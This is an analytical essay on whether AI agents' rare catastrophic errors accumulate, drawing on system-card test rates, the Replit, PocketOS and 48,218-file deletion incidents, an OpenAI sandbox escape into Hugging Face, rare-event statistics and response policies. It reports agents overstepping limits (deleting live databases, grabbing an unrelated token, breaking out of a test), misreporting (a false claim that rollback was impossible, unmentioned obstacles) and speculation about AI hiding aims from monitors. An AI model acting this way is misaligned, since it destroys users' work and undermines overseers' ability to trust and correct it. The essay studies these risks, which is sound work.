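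Combining several answers to a question made the models' errors less erratic. An agent could do something similar by drafting the same command ten times and running it only if the drafts agree. It would have to compare the drafts before acting, because a later comparison can't undo an action such as deleting a database. This check also wouldn't catch systematic errors, because all ten drafts would contain the same mistake.

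### Destructive actions in company tests

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its results on safety tests, some of which check directly for harmful actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the results of a test for destructive actions on production systems (the live systems that customers use).

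| Model | Share of test cases in which the model failed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

The rate fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier level while the models became much more capable. Mythos Preview's 0.8% is a share of cases in a test for destructive behaviour, so the model would not necessarily do something destructive in one of every 125 ordinary jobs. The precision of that figure depends on the number of cases. One failure in 125 cases and 80 failures in 10,000 both come to 0.8%, but the first could easily be due to chance.

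Anthropic found worse behaviour in earlier versions of Mythos Preview than in the final one. It was "fairly confident" that the earlier versions were trying to finish users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing hidden goals. The minefield argument is about this kind of error. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement, though its summary doesn't give a rate. In tests of realistic web browsing and office work on a computer, it found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised payments, losing data or getting around controls. In November 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests the newer model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked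 its work, such as a missing file. A user who doesn't hear about the obstacle is less likely to catch a mistake, so an agent can take fewer bad actions and still be harder to supervise.

A low score on one test can also be misleading. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems, under conditions like those behind an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that incident, did not find it encouraging that several specific kinds of bad behaviour were common in GPT-5.6 but almost absent in Astra. A model could score zero because its judgement had improved in general, or because its developers had corrected only that kind of behaviour. In the second case, it might do just as badly as before in a situation nobody had thought to test.

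### Are errors falling fast enough?

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. Under Ord's constant-rate model, an agent's failures per hour of work would then fall to a tenth. Total failures would still rise if people gave agents more than ten times as much work.

Harder tasks can also cancel the improvement, as in the earlier comparison of an old and a new model. An agent with a 2.7-hour horizon fails half the time on 2.7-hour tasks. Its successor, with a 27-hour horizon, also fails half the time on 27-hour tasks, but each failure may spoil ten times as much work.

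The limited evidence from real use suggests that success rates are rising even as tasks get harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeeded more often. Use was also growing rapidly, with researchers often running several agents at once, so total failures may still have risen. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon for its own work grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts from METR's trend implied. Assuming that the failure rate falls tenfold each year may therefore be too optimistic outside tests.

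The rate of harmful actions fell enough in Anthropic's test to outweigh large increases in attempts and in damage per error. In the three-factor formula, if the error rate falls to about a thirtieth while attempts increase tenfold and the damage per error doubles, expected harm still falls by about a third. This applies to real work only if the error rate there has fallen as much as it did in the test. To check that, a company would have to publish how many harmful actions its agents took in ordinary use and how many attempts they made.

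More capable systems probably make fewer serious errors per attempt, at least of the kinds developers already test for, but nobody knows whether they make fewer in total. The evidence is weakest for catastrophes, because developers reduced the errors they test for after seeing examples of them, and there are no examples of an AI catastrophe to learn from.

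## What do the accidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

AI agents have caused accidents in real use. For three of these accidents, the people affected have given enough detail to allow a comparison with the minefield argument. In each case, an agent helping to build software deleted data that nobody had asked it to delete.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app for SaaStr's members. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database.

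According to SaaStr, the agent "panicked" when some database queries came back empty, and ran destructive commands. SaaStr's account doesn't explain what the deletion was supposed to fix. The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. It could reach the live data because Replit used the same database for testing and for real users, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

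The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's beginner's guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good, so the false report could have done more harm than the deletion.

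Much of this account comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began giving each app separate databases for testing and live use.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. As Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

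The agent looked for an access token, a kind of digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume, which contained the live database and backups, in nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. If that is true, this is a real case of the mistake described earlier, in which a model knows that it should never delete a live database but doesn't know which database is live. Crane calls the answer a confession, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not always reliable, as the Replit agent's claim about the rollback showed.

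The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

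Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that all Railway tokens give full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both say that the deletion took effect immediately. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, leaving time to cancel it, but the agent used an interface meant for other programs, which had no delay. Railway has since added one.

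### 48,218 files, September 2026

The third accident is the least certain, because everything known about it comes from one developer's Reddit post. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, found no independent confirmation of the loss.

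The developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, was working on software that analyses the past prices of stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told Claude Code to test its repairs on a "mirror", a copy of the project, and to leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

The last one required a fresh mirror. The existing script could not update the old mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to Craig's working files elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed these links and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

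The script also damaged the project's local version history, and Craig had no up-to-date copy anywhere else. After the script had finished, the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." Antipov doesn't mention any recovery. He adds that Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but that on Windows, which Craig was using, the sandbox needs an extra component to work.

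### What caused the losses?

| Accident | Many attempts | Poor judgement | Excessive permissions | Inadequate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Possibly, after more than 100 hours of work | Yes | Yes | No |
| PocketOS | No evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Railway could recover the data |
| 48,218 files | Possibly, in the last of 11 jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Poor judgement and excessive permissions contributed to all three accidents, and either would have been much less harmful without the other. The PocketOS agent's wrong guess could have been harmless if the token had worked only for web addresses. A better understanding of the storage system could have prevented the damage even with the same token.

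The number of attempts is harder to assess. Craig's agent deleted more than 500 files a second, but it did so with a single script, which counts here as one attempt. Eleven jobs, one of which went badly, are too few to estimate an error rate. A long session gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong, but none of these accounts shows an agent trying one thing after another until something disastrous got through.

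### Which premises do the accidents support?

The accidents give the most support to the premise that no judge reliably stops bad attempts. Lemkin had given his warnings in writing, and Crane's agent was under written rules against destructive actions. Crane concludes that such instructions can only advise a model, and that the systems the model uses have to enforce the limits. SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze. The agents ignored or misapplied their instructions, but these were weak judges, and the accidents don't show that the agents would have got past a properly restricted token or a deletion delay.

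The accidents also show that each attempt has some chance of causing an accident. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, or about whether either chance is falling. Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo its own error. But people may have used that model far more than its predecessors, so the error rate could still have fallen a lot.

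None of the accidents supports the fourth premise, that one bad attempt can do very large harm that nobody can undo. Lemkin and Crane got their data back, and Craig's loss, if permanent, affected one developer's project. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes an agent that was supposed to remove temporary files but deleted more than 15,000 of an investor's family photos, which he recovered from iCloud. These recoveries depended on copies that the agents had not reached, but some things that matter, such as a living ecosystem, have no copy.

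The evidence on the last premise, that no earlier warning halts the process, is mixed. Replit and Railway both fixed the weaknesses their accidents exposed. But nine months after Lemkin lost his database, Crane lost his while using different products with a similar weakness. Warnings seem to work quite well at the company that has the accident and less well elsewhere. Within a single run, there was hardly time for a warning, because someone watching Crane's screen would have had nine seconds to notice and react.

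### An incident that required skill

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were trying to solve an internal cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the models took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

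Some of this fits the minefield argument. The models made a great many attempts, nothing stopped them in time, and according to OpenAI, they were trying to get the test solution, not to harm Hugging Face. They resemble the hypothetical agent that broke into an airline's database to get a seat.

The capability view explains the incident at least as well. A much weaker model could have taken just as many actions without breaking in, because that required a series of difficult steps that built on one another. By contrast, any model that can run commands has enough skill to delete a database.

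The reduced safeguards also limit what the incident shows about ordinary use. OpenAI had partly removed the judge, so the incident is poor evidence that a judge would have failed. It does show that developers can misjudge how well a sandbox contains a capable model, so attempts that look harmless because they are isolated may still cause harm.

### The television season that AI did not delete

In October 2026, reports spread that an AI agent had erased an entire season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, shortly before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the original report, which appeared in the newspaper Aftonbladet. Unnamed sources told Aftonbladet that the production company had given an agent access to the server holding the finished episodes, and that the agent had wiped out hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical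 breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI.

Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim as disputed on the first day. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the episodes and a backup had failed, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 is not a neutral party, but its explanation comes from an investigation, while the story about the agent came from unnamed people.

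Some coverage continued to blame AI after the correction. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation in a line under the headline, but the article then tells the story as if an agent had done it. The next day, Utley (2026) still blamed AI in the headline *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*.

Something similar happened to the PocketOS story. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public list of AI incidents, records "significant data loss" and is dated the day Crane announced the recovery. Almost six months later, Prada's article still described an agent as having basically wiped out someone's entire company.

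Someone counting accidents from headlines would therefore have included one that did not involve AI and thought another much worse than it was. People also delete things by mistake, as the Swedish case shows, and a list of AI accidents cannot show whether agents do so more often than the people they replace.

### What the reports leave out

Reporting can also make accidents look rarer than they are. A company that restores its files from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, and one that loses customers' data may want to keep the loss private. Lemkin and Crane run companies and could get a chief executive's attention with a public post. Public lists of accidents have the same gaps because they rely heavily on the press. For example, the AI Incident Database documents the Replit accident with articles such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*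 (2025).

The companies involved also have products to sell. When explaining the PocketOS accident, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own tools for agents. The explanation may still be true, and Crane confirmed the most important part, that the data was recovered. But Crane had an interest too, since he was angry with his suppliers and had contacted lawyers. The facts that both sides accept are the safest to rely on.

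Even a complete list of accidents would not show how likely an accident is per attempt, because nobody counts the attempts that go well. Even with that count, unreported accidents would make the rate look too low. If agents take 100 billion actions in a year and newspapers report 100 serious accidents, the rate appears to be one in a billion. But if only one accident in 1,000 reaches the newspapers, the true rate is one in a million.

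### How many actions cannot be undone?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides part of the missing denominator. It examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, in each of which an agent uses a tool once, for example to run a command or send a message. They came from the service that lets other companies build products on Anthropic's models. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had Claude, not people, classify the calls.

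About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. (This figure has nothing to do with the 0.8% failure rate in Anthropic's test of destructive actions.)

A share of 0.8% is small, but it comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. If the world's agents took a billion actions a day, the same share would be 8 million. Most of these would be harmless, since a correct email, for example, doesn't need to be taken back. The study measures how often agents take actions they could not undo, but not how often those actions are wrong.

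The accident rate depends heavily on which actions are counted. In the example with 100 reported accidents in 100 billion actions, only 800 million actions would be irreversible. If all the accidents came from those, the reported rate would be one in 8 million irreversible actions, 125 times the rate for all actions. A company that gave an agent mainly irreversible work would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the lower figure.

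It is also hard to tell from a single tool call whether an action is reversible, since that may depend on a backup elsewhere. Craig's agent ran what looked like a routine clean-up script, and a model classifying the call might have missed the links, as the agent did. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see whole runs or any later checks by customers, and that some actions may have been simulations. The study covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

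Agents were already doing some work outside software where mistakes could be serious. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1, where an error would have no consequences, to 10, where it could do substantial harm. Moving containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. An accident with any of these could be bad, but it would be far less serious than a catastrophe.

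The study also found that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

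This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is slowly going wrong. It offers little protection against a nine-second deletion, which only a check before the action could have stopped. Humans had some involvement in 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, where an agent's actions are hardest to predict, compared with 87% on the simplest.

A better record would count the harmful actions along with the harmless ones. Schneier on Security proposes a "Genie coefficient", which would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. Each failure would be weighted by the harm it would cause, so one deleted database would outweigh many clumsy edits. An agent could not earn a perfect score by refusing to do anything. The proposed tests would run in isolated copies of real systems and include tempting shortcuts. They would measure how often an agent takes a shortcut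 when one is available, but a company would still need its own records to know how often its agents encounter shortcuts in real work.

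## How could anyone measure a chance too small to observe?

No AI agent has yet caused a catastrophe in the sense used here, but this puts only a loose upper limit on p, the chance of catastrophe per attempt.

Suppose a system has made n attempts without a catastrophe. A common way to set an upper limit on p is to ask how large it could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record. This means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is very close to

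p = 3/n

After a million attempts without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on p, the chance of catastrophe per attempt, is about three in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were that high, the next million attempts would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. But p could also be zero, which fits the record even better.

A clean record has to be much longer than the future period it is meant to cover. Being 95% confident that the next N attempts carry at most a 1% risk in total requires about 300N clean attempts. If the world's agents keep making attempts at the same rate, a 1% limit for the next ten years would require a clean record of about 3,000 years.

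### Driverless cars and flight software

Engineers in other fields have also faced this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without causing a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

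Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is below the human rate. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough, and that the task gets harder as the cars improve.

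The requirements for aircraft are stricter still. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

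Testing can still take too long even if engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

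They could also have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version errs once in a million inputs, and the errors are independent, two versions will err together only about three times in a trillion inputs. But independence is hard to show. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The engineers might then assume independence and calculate a risk more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Different language models also often make the same mistakes.

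AI developers can speed up testing by running thousands of copies of an agent at once and giving them jobs faster than customers would. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a program that receives one input a day in real use, but that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would take only 1.3 years to test to the aircraft standard. However, test runs are of little use unless someone can tell which ones went wrong, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

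### Why tests have to resemble real use

The 3/n limit holds only if the attempts so far are like a random sample of future attempts. Suppose one job in 100 involves hazardous laboratory work, with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, and the other jobs carry no risk. The overall p is then one in a million. If a developer tested the agent on a billion office jobs and no laboratory jobs, the rule would give a limit of three in a billion, which is more than 300 times too low.

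Sandboxes create a similar problem. A million safe attempts in a sandbox can't show how likely a catastrophe is outside it, because the sandbox was there to prevent one. The attempts are evidence only of what the agent tries to do, and that matters outside the sandbox only if the agent would try the same things there.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways that test conditions can differ from conditions in use. An AI system's behaviour might drift during long runs when developers have tested only short ones. Developers may test it on work that people can easily grade and then use it for work that nobody can. Users as a group may also put far more effort into jailbreaks than the testers did. When a new version of the model replaces an old one, it is unclear how much of the old version's record should count.

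Clymer and colleagues recommend extending use in stages that each differ only a little from the last. If longer runs cause more failures, for example, developers will see failures increase as they gradually lengthen the runs. This works for independent failures but less well for a flaw that many copies share, because the copies could all fail together without any gradual increase beforehand.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

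A test that records only whether a model misbehaved doesn't show how likely it was to do so. One request may have had a one-in-ten chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-trillion chance, but if neither did, both count as safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in probability to predict failures that had not yet happened.

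The researchers first had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the tested model would give a particular harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could calculate the probability of a whole answer even if the model would almost never write it.

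They then took a small sample of requests, between 100 and 1,000, and kept the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. The last step was to extrapolate from these ten to a much larger number of requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assumed a power law for its logarithm:

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−b)

Here A and b are constants they estimated from the ten riskiest requests. They based the assumption on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

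Suppose Q is one in a million for 100 requests and one in 10,000 for 1,000 requests. The number of zeros falls from six to four, or by a third. Under the power law, it falls by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have about a one-in-460 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could therefore expect harmful answers in a large release even if a test of 1,000 requests had produced none.

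The same curve gives the chance that at least one request in a large batch succeeds. The calculation uses the minefield formula with a different p for each attempt. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single request was very risky.

The forecasts were useful but far from exact. When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a wider set of tests of the riskiest request, 72% were that close. The average error in those tests was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and about 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

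The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that gave the model a job, such as medical assistant or salesperson. The forecasts were fairly accurate too, though a model's answer to a test question may not match what it would do as an agent.

None of the forecasts covered more than about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Going from 1,000 requests to the billions that popular models receive each day means extrapolating by a factor of a million or more. Jones and colleagues think this requires only a little more extrapolation on their graph. That seems optimistic, because in one set of experiments their overestimates grew as they forecast to larger numbers of requests. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source,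 whereas real attackers change their requests when one fails, and honest users find new uses for a model as it improves.

Another limit for the minefield argument is that somebody has to specify the bad output in advance. This is possible for a command that deletes a database, but much harder for a plausible design whose danger nobody has recognised, or for a disaster that takes an agent hundreds of steps. Even a perfect forecast would give only the chance that the model produces a harmful action, not the chance that the action has irreversible effects on a huge scale.

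Newer methods make rare outputs easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*, in which researchers alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, then correct the measured rate for the alteration. If the altered model gives harmful answers a tenth of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give those answers, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate that low from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answer.

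*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event methods to a different behaviour, extreme consumption of resources, in twelve models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. But scoring an estimate requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for a catastrophe.

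### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Counting lesser accidents might be another way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose accidents ten times as costly are ten times as rare. If there have been 1,000 accidents that cost over $1 million, we should expect about one that costs over $1 billion, so we could estimate the rate of billion-dollar accidents before seeing any. But this works only if large and small accidents have the same causes. We can learn very little from a thousand deleted databases about how likely an agent is to design an organism that spreads out of control.

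People disagree about whether harm from AI will grow step by step. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, discussed this in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a LessWrong post about a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It distinguishes the time before AI can do this, when people can survive their failures and learn from them, from the time after, when one failure would be fatal.

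Barak sees no such sharp line. He expects AI to take on the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and its failures to grow at each stage. If AI is heading towards an extinction event, he expects the size of the harms to rise exponentially well before then. That would give people many chances to correct course, though he accepts that they might waste them all.

One commenter replied that current safety methods make failures above a certain severity less likely but do not eliminate them, so the methods are "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". Suppose the worst AI accident costs $10 million one year, $100 million the next and $1 billion the year after. Everyone can see that accidents are getting worse. Now suppose instead that the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and then to 1%, while ordinary accidents stay the same size. The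 danger is growing just as steadily, but the accidents people observe don't show it.

Both patterns seem possible, for different dangers. Damage to computer systems probably grows with an agent's permissions, as Barak expects. Harm that spreads by itself may not come in intermediate sizes, since an organism either spreads or dies out.

Several commenters objected that an AI with bad aims would hide them. They argued that if it could do only moderate harm, it would wait, because a failed attempt would lead people to shut it down. Barak doubted that AI systems would be perfect at hiding while they were still imperfect at everything else. He thought that with many copies from several companies, some would give themselves away. The commenters' objection has little force in the minefield argument, where the agent does harm by mistake and so has no reason to delay an action it doesn't know is dangerous.

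Another objection does apply to mistakes. A commenter who had worked with Barak on a study of scheming expected companies to train models against whatever misbehaviour they observed, without fixing the underlying problem. Observed misbehaviour would then fall to zero, which would look like progress. The same could happen with accidents if developers fixed the causes of the small ones they saw but not those of a large one.

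### First critical tries

Yudkowsky often describes the central problem of AI safety as having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first one where failure would be fatal. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that people make such tries all the time. If a bottle of water contained a deadly poison, someone who drank from it could not learn from the mistake. This doesn't worry people because poison is so unlikely. By the same reasoning, an agent's attempt is dangerous only if the chance of catastrophe is high enough to matter, even when the catastrophe would be final.

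Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar enough situations with lower stakes. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that could take over the world if they chose to, whether one acts alone, several coordinate, or each seeks power separately. In the last case, he expects people to have a better chance if the attempts are spread over a long period, because people can deal with one before the next begins. Spacing should help with accidents too.

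Yudkowsky returned to the subject on LessWrong in 2026 with examples from space travel. In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions that might have repaired it. Yudkowsky argued that the ability to correct mistakes doesn't help when a mistake destroys that ability. An agent that deletes a database along with its backups makes the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale.

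One reader answered that more careful testing on Earth could have caught the Viking error before the mission. Others argued that critics had misunderstood Yudkowsky, who accepted that people could learn from earlier failures but doubted that they would learn enough. How much they can learn depends on how similar the earlier failures are to the fatal one, and the discussion did not settle this.

Another commenter noted that surviving the first critical try is not enough, because a second and a third will follow. The earlier rule about falling risks then applies to the whole series.

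### What a warning is worth

The fifth premise of the minefield argument is that no earlier warning halts the process. Suppose each attempt has a chance c of causing a catastrophe and a chance w of causing a visible accident that makes people stop everything. Otherwise, the attempts continue. The process must eventually end in one of these two ways, and the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

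c/(c + w)

If c is one in a billion and w is one in a million, this is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Without warnings, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% after a billion attempts and would keep rising towards 100%. With warnings, it never exceeds 0.1%, however long people are willing to let the system run.

The formula also makes part of the measurement problem easier, because it depends only on the ratio of c to w and not on how small each one is. If warnings are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, the formula gives 0.1% whether c is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

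Clymer and colleagues use the same formula in their discussion of safety cases. They reject the simple calculation for n independent attempts, partly because developers would react to a failed attempt. They call this planned reaction a *response policy*. In their strictest example, a company that catches an AI system in a clear and competent attempt to cause a catastrophe withdraws all its AI systems until it has shown again that they are safe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before anyone catches a failed one.

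They suggest staging attempts in a test environment to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that monitors catch it. Suppose testers stage 1,000 attempts. Monitors catch 500, five succeed, and the rest fail unnoticed. If attempts continue at these rates, the chance that one succeeds before monitors catch any is 5/505, or about 1%. A thousand trials are enough for a rough estimate because testers don't have to wait for a rare event to occur naturally. The result still depends on how closely the staged attempts resemble real ones.

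Clymer and colleagues warn that real attempts would not be independent, because an AI system that fails without being noticed may learn how the monitoring works. They propose letting the system practise before the test. Road Runner showed that an agent making honest mistakes can find a gap in its oversight by trial and error, even though it isn't trying to get past the monitors.

All of this assumes that people act on the warning. If they respond to only a fraction h of the accidents, w in the formula becomes h × w. The table uses the same values of c and w as before.

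| Share of warnings that lead to a halt | Chance that the catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| None | 100% |

People might well ignore most warnings, and the Replit accident did not prevent the one at PocketOS. But a single accident can have a very large effect. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that public anger over one crash could shut down the whole driverless car industry.

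Restarting without fixing anything also wastes the warning. Each restart brings another 0.1% chance that the catastrophe comes first, so the total chance of catastrophe after 1,000 restarts is about 63%.

A slow response can be as bad as none. Suppose the world's agents make a billion attempts a day, and people take a week to understand an accident and stop the agents. That week allows seven billion more attempts. If c is one in a billion, a catastrophe during the week is almost certain. If c is one in a trillion, the chance is 0.7%.

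Finally, developers can make warnings rarer without making catastrophes rarer. If they fix the causes of 99% of visible accidents but leave c unchanged, the chance that the catastrophe comes before any visible accident rises from 0.1% to 9%. The fall in accidents is good for users, but it isn't evidence that a catastrophe has become less likely unless the fixes also dealt with whatever might cause one.
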